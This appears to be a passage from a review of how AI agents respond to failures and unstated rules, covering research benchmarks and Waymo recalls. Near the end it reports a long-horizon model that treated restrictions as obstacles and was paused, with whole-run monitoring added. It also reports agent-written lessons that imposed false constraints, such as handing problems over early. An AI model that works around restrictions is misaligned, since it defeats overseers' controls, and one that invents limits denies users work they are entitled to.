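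In these experiments, nothing in the context marked the earlier answers as wrong, so they can't show how large models respond to a recorded failure. *RoboQuest* (2026) comes closer to showing this, and it tests newer models. An agent has to open a box with a chain of sliding bolts that block one another. When the agent could see the mechanism, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both succeeded in 94.4% of episodes. When a cover hid it, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 96.4% and Opus 5.5 in only 36.8%. In 12 of 26 failed attempts, Opus 5.5 pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan. Unwarranted persistence therefore still occurs in some of the strongest models and is nearly absent in others. None of these studies measured the corrective gain of a large model, so it is unknown whether copying causes this persistence.

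### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

Copying is one way a record can mislead a model. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes another, which affects even a model that predicts its training data perfectly. It arises when the data come from experts who knew something the model can't observe.

In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the recordings don't include what the expert knew. The prize is in each box half the time, so the model picks each box half the time. Suppose it picks box 1. In the recordings, box 1 always contained the prize when the expert picked it, so the model now predicts the prize with certainty, as it would have done for box 2. But the model picked at random, so the real chance is still 50%.

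Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. The model updates its belief as it would after watching the expert:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle term is the probability that an expert who knew θ would choose a. The model chose without knowing θ, so its choice is no evidence and the term has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a), from causal inference, marks an action as an intervention, something the agent did rather than observed. The agent may still learn from the result.

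A second example shows how the mistake can lead a model to repeat a failed action. A slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best as it is if another arm is. But an uncorrected model also counts the pull itself as evidence, because the expert would pull arm 3 six times as often if it were the best. Together, these double the odds of arm 3 against each other arm. The table gives the belief that arm 3 is the best after repeated failures, calculated from the two formulas.

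| Failures with arm 3 | Own choices count as evidence | Only results count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.3% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds with each method. The uncorrected model settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. In one, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five. In all three corrected runs, the model mostly pulled the best arm by the end.

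The same thing could happen in the chest game. An expert who knows the state of every lock uses the key only on ordinary locks, so every failure with the key in the expert's games is caused by a jam. If a model trained to imitate this expert tried the key and failed, it would treat the lock as ordinary and keep using the key however often it failed. The models that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained learned to hedge correctly because the script they imitated had no access to the state of the lock and chose its tool from the failures alone.

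To correct the mistake in training, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act while an expert who knows the hidden fact names the best action at each step. The model learns to predict the expert's choice from a history that contains its own actions. Those actions don't depend on the hidden fact, so the model learns not to treat them as evidence about it. Recordings alone are not enough, however many there are, because nobody can ask the expert what to do after an action the expert did not take. How to learn from recordings was an open problem in 2021.

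Later work has mainly clarified when the mistake matters. According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the mistake is large when most of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from the expert's choices, and small when most comes from the environment's response. The mistake should therefore matter more for a key that sometimes jams than for a wall that stops every step. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper, guesses "Maxwell", and then treats its guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author. These papers develop the theory but don't show that this mechanism makes language-model agents repeat failed calls.

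Gumaan's measurements weakly suggest that a model may be more likely to repeat a failed call when the context presents it as the model's own action. Repetition became 0.71 nats more likely when the error message included a second copy of the call, and 3.33 nats more likely when the second copy was another failed attempt by the model. If only the presence of the text mattered, the two increases should be similar. However, a second attempt also repeats the layout around the call, which may make copying easier, and the quotation in the error message had a clear effect in only one of the two models. A better test would show a model the same failed call in the same layout, once as its own action and once as another agent's.

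## Language-model agents in environments with unstated rules

An agent that no longer copies its failed calls still has to work out why they failed. A common test is ALFWorld, a set of simulated households where the agent acts by typing commands. The agent can hold only one object at a time and must stand in front of an object to use it, but its instructions mention neither rule. If it tries a forbidden action, the environment returns "Nothing happened".

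### Inferring the one-object rule

Suppose the task is to put two bars of soap in the bin. The agent takes the first bar from the countertop and tries to take the second, but nothing happens. It might be too far away or using the wrong wording, but both are unlikely because it has just taken the first bar from the same place with the same command. Three explanations remain. The second bar may be fixed to the countertop, the agent may be unable to hold two bars of soap, or it may be unable to hold two objects of any kind. This invented trace separates them:

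| Action | Result | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|
| Take the second bar while holding the first | Nothing happened | Fixed bar, no two bars, no two objects |
| Put the first bar back | Success | The same three |
| Take the second bar | Success | No two bars, no two objects |
| Take a cloth while holding the second bar | Nothing happened | No two objects, or no two bars and a fixed cloth |
| Put the second bar back | Success | The same two |
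| Take the cloth | Success | No two objects |

ALFWorld has no random failures, so the agent could learn only by varying its actions. A limit on total weight would still fit the results equally well.

The agent can finish the task without most of these steps. After the first failure, it can take the first bar of soap to the bin and come back for the second. It then never learns whether the limit applies only to soap or to all objects, which matters once it has to carry other things, such as a plate and a cup. Finishing the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has inferred the rule.

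Training an agent in one environment seems to help it little in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in one of five text environments and then tested it in all five. Before this training, the model succeeded in 26.6% of ALFWorld attempts. Its success rate there was 92.0% after training in ALFWorld, but only 16.8% to 31.5% after training in one of the other four environments.

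ALFWorld's strict checks and uninformative replies, which Xi and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation. TextCraft, a crafting game in the study, matches ALFWorld on all five properties they list, including strict checks and sparse rewards, yet training in any of the other environments improved the model's results in TextCraft.

Another environment, BabyAI, gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. After the model trained in BabyAI, its score in an online shop without such a list fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model had come to depend on the list. Huang and Ontañón's agents similarly kept selecting unusable units when they no longer had their mask.

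### An actor and a thinker

Chen and colleagues developed Test-Time Exploration, a method for finding unstated rules with two models, an actor and a thinker. The actor writes a short thought and a command at each step. Every six steps, the thinker reads the whole record and writes a longer analysis, which is added to the actor's context. The analysis usually contains a summary of progress, a guess at the rule behind recent failures and a new plan. The thinker is instructed not to assume that the environment is faulty, and to plan tests of any guess it is unsure about.

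The thinker is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that first learned to imitate the analyses of a larger model. It then went through reinforcement learning in two environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks:

1. A strong agent plays through a task, and the researchers divide its run into stages at the points where its score rises.
2. A weak model attempts each stage. The researchers drop the stages that it completes within five steps.
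3. The thinker reads the record of the weak model's first five steps, which may contain mistakes, and writes several alternative analyses.
4. After each analysis, an actor with fixed weights continues for up to ten steps.
5. An analysis earns a reward of 1 if the actor's score rises and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then makes the successful analyses more likely.

The reward depends only on progress, so a wrong guess followed by a useful plan earns the full reward, and a correct guess that the actor can't use earns nothing. Each training run contained only one analysis because it is hard to tell which of several deserves the credit. When more than six analyses shared a reward, training collapsed.

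The researchers tested the method in five environments, where a score from 0 to 100 measures how much of a task the agent completes. The trained thinker raised the average score from 27.8 to 46.7 with LLaMA3-8B as the actor and from 40.9 to 54.3 with Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues describe these gains as 14 to 19 points, although the smaller one is slightly under 14.

### Did the thinker infer the rules?

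The thinker trained in two of the five environments, so it helps to separate those two from the other three. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Actor | Thinker | Two training environments | Three new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | None | 26.2 | 28.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 28.4 | 31.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 59.5 | 38.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 34.7 | 34.6 |
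| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 59.9 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 65.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 83.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 81.1 | 40.5 |

Training the thinker helped most in the environments where it had trained. It may have learned their rules during training. If so, it had nothing to infer during the test. Actors can learn what they need this way. A Qwen2.5-7B actor trained directly in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld scored 97.8 and 83.1 without a thinker, and adding one hardly changed either score.

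The new environments are a better test of inference. In them, training the thinker added 6.6 points for one actor and 2.5 for the other. With the Qwen actor, an untrained thinker ten times as large did better than the trained one. In PDDL, a set of planning puzzles, the trained thinker lowered the Qwen actor's success rate from 18.3% to 8.3%, though this is a difference of only six tasks out of 60.

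Chen and colleagues also measured repetition. Action diversity is the number of different actions divided by the number of steps, and the action repetition rate is the share of steps taken up by the three most common actions. If an agent uses one command ten times, a second four times, a third twice and four others once each, its diversity is 7/20, or 35%, and its repetition rate is 16/20, or 80%. For LLaMA3-8B, the trained thinker made both the actions and the observations the actor received more diverse and less repetitive.

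This shows that the actor got stuck less often, but an agent that typed random commands would also score well on both measures. The repetition rate also depends on the length of the run. An agent that succeeds with six different actions has a repetition rate of 50%, because three of its six steps count as the most common ones.

The published analyses suggest that scores can also improve because the agent gets useful reminders of unfinished steps. One analysis, by Qwen2.5-72B, describes all the replies as reasonable, notes that the agent has not yet washed a plate, and includes a plan to go to the sink. This involves no hidden rule. An analysis by the trained thinker comes closer to inference. It lists three possible reasons why the command "go to outside" has failed repeatedly and includes a plan to try the hallway door, but it doesn't settle on a rule.

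Nobody scored the thinker's guesses for correctness or tested its plans without the guesses. Changing the rule, as researchers can in the Game of Hidden Rules, would test more directly whether the thinker infers rules from the record. If the agent could hold two objects, a thinker that does so should stop mentioning the one-object limit, while one that had memorised ALFWorld might keep mentioning it.

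The method takes about 1.4 times as long as running the actor alone. In another comparison, making five attempts and keeping the best gave a higher average score (66.3 against 55.5) but took five times as long. It also requires a fresh start for each attempt and a way to tell which went best.

### Rules that the error message states

When an agent breaks an unstated rule, the error message sometimes reveals it. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen et al., 2025) examined over 1.5 million lines of logs from a system in which several agents, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, divided up research tasks. When an agent tried to load a forbidden Python library such as pandas, the error message often listed the permitted ones. In multiple runs, the agent ignored the list and tried another forbidden library.

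In 70 other cases, an agent called a tool by the wrong name, for example "final_answer" instead of "final_answer_tool", and didn't correct itself although the error message listed the valid names. Agents also reached the step limit in 310 cases, often after responding to a timeout warning by repeating the call with the same parameters. Some of those retries may have been reasonable, since a timeout can be temporary, but trying a second forbidden library is harder to justify.

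These counts don't show how common the behaviour is, because Pei and colleagues don't report how often agents received such a message and corrected themselves. The system made 1,714 errors on the 165 tasks of one benchmark, GAIA, so the 70 wrong names are a small part of the total. The cause is also uncertain. An agent may fail to use the list, or the wording of the failed call may make a similar call more likely.

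Pei and colleagues' remedy, SCOPE, has a language model turn errors and inefficient steps into short guidelines and add them to the agent's instructions during the task. On GAIA, the effect depended on where the guidelines went:

| Guidelines | Errors | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,714 | 32.7% |
| In the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | 1,461 | 46.1% |
| In the user prompt (the message that sets the task) | 1,000 | 41.2% |

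The agents made the fewest errors when guidelines were in the user prompt, but solved more tasks when guidelines were in the system prompt. Pei and colleagues suspect that agents followed the user prompt too strictly and stopped exploring too early.

### Solutions that agents saw and ignored

Agents also overlook helpful information when nothing has gone wrong. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In two of them, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents manage email, calendars and similar apps, it was a command described as returning the complete solution to the task. The researchers recorded how often agents came across the solution and how often they then opened, ran or requested it. The results cover three models, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7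 and a version of Command A Reasoning.

| Benchmark | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

To check whether agents suspected a trap or considered the solution cheating, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify what the agents wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use. It found no case of suspicion and few in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the solution in 78% of these cases, and GLM-4.7 didn't mention it in nearly all of them. This is reasonable evidence of inattention, but the judge was one of the tested models, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its choice.

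The agents could use the solutions when directed to. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of attempts. Asking the model, when it discovered the solution, whether anything it had seen might be relevant raised this to 53%, and telling it to find and run the file raised it to 95%. The file's name made little difference. On SWE-bench Verified, the model opened a file called "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md" in 7% of attempts.

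More reasoning increased use of the solution on Terminal-Bench, from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest, but not in AppWorld, where it stayed near zero. On SWE-bench Verified, giving the agent a special tool for editing files lowered use from 17% to 11%, although the agent completed slightly more tasks. The researchers suggest that agents with a familiar tool start using it instead of exploring the environment first. If so, a strong prior strategy can make an agent overlook opportunities as well as constraints.

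The experiment doesn't measure how agents respond to failure, because finding a solution is not negative feedback. But an agent that overlooks a clearly labelled solution could also overlook a reply that contradicts its assumptions. To infer a rule from that reply, the agent must first treat it as relevant.

### Lessons that repair one task

An agent that notices a failure and writes down a lesson may still have learned only how to repair that one task. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, using agents with fixed weights that could store lessons between tasks as notes, a document describing skills, or guidance in the harness.

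Each agent attempted tasks that its model had already failed three times. It stored lessons only from failed attempts and never received a verdict or a correct answer. The researchers then gave it a second try at the failed task and periodically tested it on a separate set of new tasks.

The agents solved some failed tasks on the second try, but their success on new tasks mostly stayed the same or fell. On a simulated version of the Reddit website, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded in 11.1% of its second tries, while its success on new tasks fell from 55.6% to 48.2%. That set had only 27 tasks, so the fall amounts to two tasks. The same pattern across many models and environments is better evidence. Extending the series to 800 ALFWorld tasks didn't produce lasting gains either.

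One exception was an online shop, where Qwen3.5-27B's score on new tasks rose from 21.6 to 32.2 when it used a method that kept a change only if the change improved results on separate validation tasks.

Many lessons were wrong. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In its lesson, the agent described the search as successful and recommended checking every container of one type before moving on to the next.

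Three annotators reviewed such lessons. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B with stored notes treated a harmful step as a success in 41% of reviewed cases and misidentified the cause of failure in 47%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which stored its lessons in the harness, the figures were 21% and 31%.

Some lessons created false constraints. One agent had to go back before starting a new search, and this became a rule to always go back from a results page. Another lesson told agents to hand a problem over after three unsuccessful explanations, even when there were repairs they hadn't tried, and later agents did so.

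Zhao and colleagues removed incorrect lessons by keeping only those that people had checked. Agents then did somewhat better on their second tries, but in four of five comparisons they did no better on new tasks than agents without any lessons. The researchers found that the remaining lessons, though correct, were still tied to particular steps of the original task.

In the household example, this would be the difference between "put the first soap bar down before taking the second" and "hold only one object at a time". Both are correct, but only the second helps when the objects are a plate and a cup. The study can't show directly that agents missed such general rules, because the researchers did not choose new tasks that depended on the same rule as a failed one. Some lessons may not have been relevant to the new tasks. A cleaner test would pair each failure with a new task in which the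 agent could break the same rule in a different way.

Agents that learned from successful attempts improved more on new tasks than agents that learned from failed ones. A failed attempt doesn't show a complete sequence of actions that works, so the agent has to find the correction itself. However, the successes came from tasks that the model could already solve reliably, so the two sets of attempts differed in their tasks as well as their outcomes. Giving agents the official verdict on their failures, or ten extra turns to investigate them, helped only a little.

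### Games without instructions

The strongest recent results come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. An agent has to explore unfamiliar games and infer their rules and goals without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). According to the software company MindStudio, the score compares the number of actions an agent needs with a human baseline. An agent that keeps repeating a failed move should therefore score worse even if it eventually wins.

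The best frontier model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both September scores are for games that ARC Prize does not publish in full, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

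The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes the model chose to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Neither description mentions help with a game's rules. The model still has to infer them, but with the adapter it can build on its earlier reasoning without recording everything important in notes.

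Memory made a larger difference than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. It solved all six levels of a game when its harness retained its reasoning and condensed the conversation, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level.

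A low score with the standard harness therefore doesn't prove that a model can't infer hidden rules. The model may infer a rule and then lose it, or lose the observations it needs to find the next one. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is a better measure of progress between models than the rise to 99.9%, because the latter also includes a change of harness.

Strands Agents, which develops agent software, claims an even larger effect, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 99.95% in the company's harness and 30.16% officially. The higher figure is the company's own, and results can depend on which games are used. ARC Prize (2026) notes that a prize-winning entrant in a competition on the same benchmark found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

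The ARC-AGI-3 results are better evidence of rule inference than the household scores. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which would be hard to achieve by trying moves until one worked. ARC Prize also observed that the model wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them. The most convincing check would be to test whether those rules correctly predict the results of moves the model hasn't tried.

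Some of this ability may come from training on similar games, in which case it might not carry over to environments that look different. Astra's success with the covered box in *RoboQuest* is some evidence that it does carry over.

Habit is also less of an obstacle in unfamiliar games than in the other studies' tasks, and the lack of instructions gives a model good reason to look for rules. A model that loads a Python library or opens a calendar already has a usual way of doing it, and nothing in the task suggests that the usual way has stopped working. The studies of ignored library lists, ignored solutions and narrow lessons did not test Astra, so it is unknown whether a model that infers the rules of a new game so efficiently would also notice a changed rule in a familiar task.

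## Hidden constraints in deployed systems

Familiar tasks often change after an agent is deployed. A road closes, a web service adds a required field, or an administrator withdraws a permission. Such constraints are harder for a deployed agent to handle than for an agent in an experiment. Its weights usually stay fixed until the next update, so a failure can't change its policy before then. Failures cost money or endanger people, so the agent can't learn through the thousands of penalties that agents needed for some rules in the Game of Hidden Rules. Negative feedback may reach the company that runs the agent but not the agent itself. The agent's designers may also not know that a hidden constraint exists, whereas researchers choose the constraint in an experiment.

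Testing tends to miss rare constraints. Suppose a constraint affects one car journey in 100,000. A test of 10,000 journeys has a 90% chance of missing it, but a fleet that makes 300,000 journeys a week will encounter it about three times a week. These numbers are invented, but 300,000 journeys a week is realistic. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was offering hundreds of thousands of rides a week by December 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

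### Who learns from a failure

Suppose an agent files expense claims for an employee, and the finance department starts rejecting claims without a project code. The online form still accepts these claims, so the agent observes a success each time. Two days later, an accountant emails the employee to reject the claim. The agent's episode has ended by then, and how the agent handles later claims depends on where people record the new requirement.

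| Where the lesson goes | Who can use it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's context | The same agent in the same episode | Until the episode ends |
| Stored notes, or a map that several agents share | Agents in later episodes | Until someone corrects or deletes it |
| The software or the weights | Every agent that gets the update | Until a later update changes it |

The employee could tell the agent about the code, but that would help only with claims in that conversation. A stored note would help with later claims too, but it could remain after the rule is dropped and become a false constraint. Engineers could also make the code a required field in the form. The agent would then get an error naming the missing field, so the constraint would no longer be hidden.

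### Cars that struck gates and chains

Driverless cars are a well-documented physical case because US manufacturers have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) counts 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury.

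Waymo owned all the recalled cars and had already updated their software between 7 November and 26 December 2024, more than four months before it decided on the recall, so no car had to go to a garage. Waymo says the update made these collisions much less likely, but gives no rates. It also doesn't report how often its cars met a gate and dealt with it correctly, so readers can't judge from the 16 collisions how large the problem was.

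Waymo attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded, which leaves open how many barriers the cars failed to detect. NHTSA (2024) noted in *Information Request ID PE24016-1*, a letter to the company, that several crashes in its wider investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". But a chain that any driver would see can still be hidden from a car if its sensors or software miss it.

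Two Waymo crash reports describe cars making contact with barriers, apparently for different reasons. In May 2024, a car turning into a university car park in Arizona touched a chain across the entrance at 3 mph, according to *Report 30270-7936* (2024). This looks like a missed obstacle. In *Report 30270-9561* (2025), a car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed gate arm, which then rose for another vehicle. The car tried to follow that vehicle through, and the arm came down on it. The car had clearly responded to the barrier, but it apparently did not account for the rule that the arm stays up for only one vehicle at a time.

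Two other crashes in 2024 involved gates that the cars had responded to. One car stopped outside a barrier, which then opened for an SUV from the other side (Waymo's *Report 30270-9192*). Another slowed and steered away from a closing gate, which still touched one of the car's sensors (Waymo's *Report 30270-8357*). The recall report doesn't list its 16 collisions one by one, so some of these four may not be among them.

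In November 2025, about a year after the update, a car in Atlanta stopped for a closed gate, then moved forward at 1 mph as the gate swung open towards it, and the two collided, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-13090*. A single collision doesn't show that the update failed, since Waymo had claimed only that it would make such collisions rarer. NHTSA has closed the wider investigation without further action, after finding 109 crashes and one injury among 367 reports, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

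### Five later recalls

Waymo filed at least five more recalls by the end of November 2026. The first three rows of the table come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 25E084 (2025), 26E026 (2026) and 26E035 (2026). The last two come from press accounts of the filings, mainly Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

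| Constraint | Vehicles | Known events | What the cars did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | 3,067 | 12 citations | Stopped or slowed, then drove on too early | New software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded road | 3,791 | 1 | Detected the water, slowed and kept going | Limits on where and when cars drive, same day |
| Freeway construction zone | 3,871 | 13 | Missed the closure or gave priority to avoiding other hazards | New software, 16–29 June 2026 |
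| Closed freeway lane | 4,488 | 11 | Entered the closed lane | No freeway trips for now |
| Police directing traffic | 4,488 | 1 crash | Stopped, then drove on when the officer was out of view | New software, September–November 2026 |

The cars in the school-bus cases had recognised the constraint. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and this had caused no known trouble with stopped school buses. In August 2025, the company changed how its software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way. Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, by monitoring its fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October, and every affected car had new software 56 days after that first case.

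But some cars kept passing school buses. On 1 December, two weeks after the update was complete, Waymo received its 20th citation of the school year from Austin, Texas, according to CBS News. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA also wants to find out what caused these later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

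The immediate cause of at least one school bus violation by a self-driving car was a person's mistake. In January 2026, the car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote human assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. A person who can help an agent interpret a constraint can also give it false evidence. An engineer who counted only the violations would not know whether to change the software or the assistant's training.

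Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation.

The freeway repair also had limited success. The events behind the July 2026 recall included five in Phoenix on one day, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on another, when cars drove between cones. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which no longer had to be confirmed first. Waymo separately improved how it identifies construction zones that are planned in advance, which gives the cars information they might miss on the road.

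Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways and that Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the US. At the end of the month, the company was still working on a repair.

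These figures are better evidence than passengers' stories, though the stories can add detail. One passenger said in CBS News's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that his car sped up among construction signs in May 2026 and that police chased it. He may be right, but he couldn't know what the car had detected.

### Did the cars persist?

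None of these documents shows a car repeating a failed action and failing again, so they are not evidence of persistence within an episode. Not all of the failures were failures of perception. The car in Arizona probably missed the chain, but the cars at the school buses recognised the constraint and prioritised another goal, and the car on the flooded road detected water that might be impassable and still drove on.

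The collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic looks like a failure of memory. According to AutoSpies, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, then drove into another vehicle after cross traffic hid the officer and the intersection looked clear. (Waymo's *Report 30270-14977*, on a collision in Austin that month, probably describes the same event.) The order to wait still applied when the officer was out of view, so the car had to remember it. The car seems to have discarded a cue that was still valid, whereas agents in the Endless T-Maze failed when they couldn't discard an old one.

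In many of these incidents, the car also received no signal during the trip that it should change its behaviour. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything still gets closer to its destination. The driving system may observe nothing that counts as a failure. The police, a road crew or a school district can see that the car broke a rule, but their complaints go to the company.

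The fleet as a whole did persist in a sense, because a failure by one car doesn't automatically change the behaviour of the others. Cars with the same software can repeat the mistake until the company updates the software, changes the maps or restricts where they drive. This resembles the agent without memory that pushes against a wall, except that a different car makes each attempt. Restrictions are the fastest remedy. Waymo imposed them on the day of the flood incident, whereas 79 days passed between the first construction-zone event in the July recall and the completion of the software update. But a restriction also keeps the cars off roads they could use safely, so it creates a kind of false constraint while it lasts.

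Waymo's recall reports show how a deployed system can fail to meet a hidden constraint and how a company fixes the problem. They don't separate the learned parts of the driving system from the hand-written ones, so they don't show whether training caused the failure.

### Inferring a restriction and respecting it

The school-bus recall shows that recognising a constraint isn't enough to make an agent obey it. Waymo's cars had already stopped or slowed for the buses, so better detection would not have helped, and Waymo had to change what took priority. Similarly, a software agent may work out from a refused request that it lacks a permission, and then either report this to the user or look for another way to finish the task.

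Persistence makes this gap more serious. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, to which OpenAI gave its staff limited access. The company observed failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured and paused access. According to OpenAI, persistence helps such models solve difficult problems but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. One such action is to treat a restriction as an obstacle to the task.

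The number of steps alone can greatly affect the risk of an unwanted action. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of an unwanted action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one is 2% over 20 steps and 63% over 1,000. An agent that becomes more likely to try something unusual after each refusal would face a higher risk.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, improved the model's behaviour on long tasks and gave users more control. It also began to monitor whole runs, because a single refused request is usually harmless but a long series may show that an agent is working against a restriction. As in the Waymo recalls, it was the company that learned from the failures and changed the system.

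Engineers can also enforce a restriction outside the model, for example by having a server refuse any request without the right permission. Such a request then fails whether or not the agent has inferred the rule. But this only works for restrictions that someone has thought to enforce. If only an accountant knows a rule, compliance still depends on the agent inferring and respecting it.

Field data on how often software agents repeat failing calls would help operators decide where to intervene. The counts from Pei and colleagues' logs cover only research tasks in a study. The rates may be quite different in a company with its own tools and permissions, so operators should measure the rates in their own systems.

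### What an operator can check in a log

Suppose an agent enters invoices into an accounting service. Invoices of £1,000 or more now need approval, but nobody has told the agent. Every failure returns only "Request failed", and the service also has occasional temporary errors. This invented log covers four invoices:

| Step | Invoice | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, £2,500 | Post | Failed |
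| 2 | A, £2,500 | Post | Failed |
| 3 | A, £2,500 | Post | Failed |
| 4 | A, £2,500 | Send for approval | Accepted |
| 5 | B, £600 | Post | Failed |
| 6 | B, £600 | Post | Accepted |
| 7 | C, £3,100 | Post | Failed |
| 8 | C, £3,100 | Send for approval | Accepted |
| 9 | D, £300 | Post | Accepted |

The operator can begin by counting how often the agent repeats a failed action. In the log, the agent did this after three of the five failures (60%).

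To judge whether the repeated attempts were justified, the operator needs to estimate how often the service fails temporarily and how often an invoice needs a different route. Suppose older logs suggest 5% and 1%, and that approval takes no longer than posting but works only for invoices that need it. By the formulas used for the key and the chest, the probability that invoice A needs a different route is 17% after one failure and 80% after two, and switching is better once it exceeds 49%. So the second attempt to post invoice A was justified, but the third was not. The log should include times, because failures during a single outage aren't independent.

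The next measure is the number of failures before a switch, which was three for invoice A and one for invoice C. An average of two would be misleading because it leaves out invoice B, where the agent succeeded without switching. It is better to calculate the switch probability separately for each number of failures. After one failure, the agent switched in one of three cases. Only invoice A had more failures, and there the agent switched after the third but not the second. With a longer log, the operator could compare these shares with the beliefs.

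It is harder to measure whether the switch carries over to similar cases. The agent switched sooner for invoice C than for invoice A, which suggests that it had learned something. If it had fully applied the rule, it would have sent invoice C for approval without trying to post it. It posted invoice D directly, so it was not following a false constraint that every invoice needs approval. But if invoices A and C came from the same supplier, the agent may have concluded that this supplier's invoices need approval. To check, the operator would need a large invoice from a different supplier and a small one from the same supplier.

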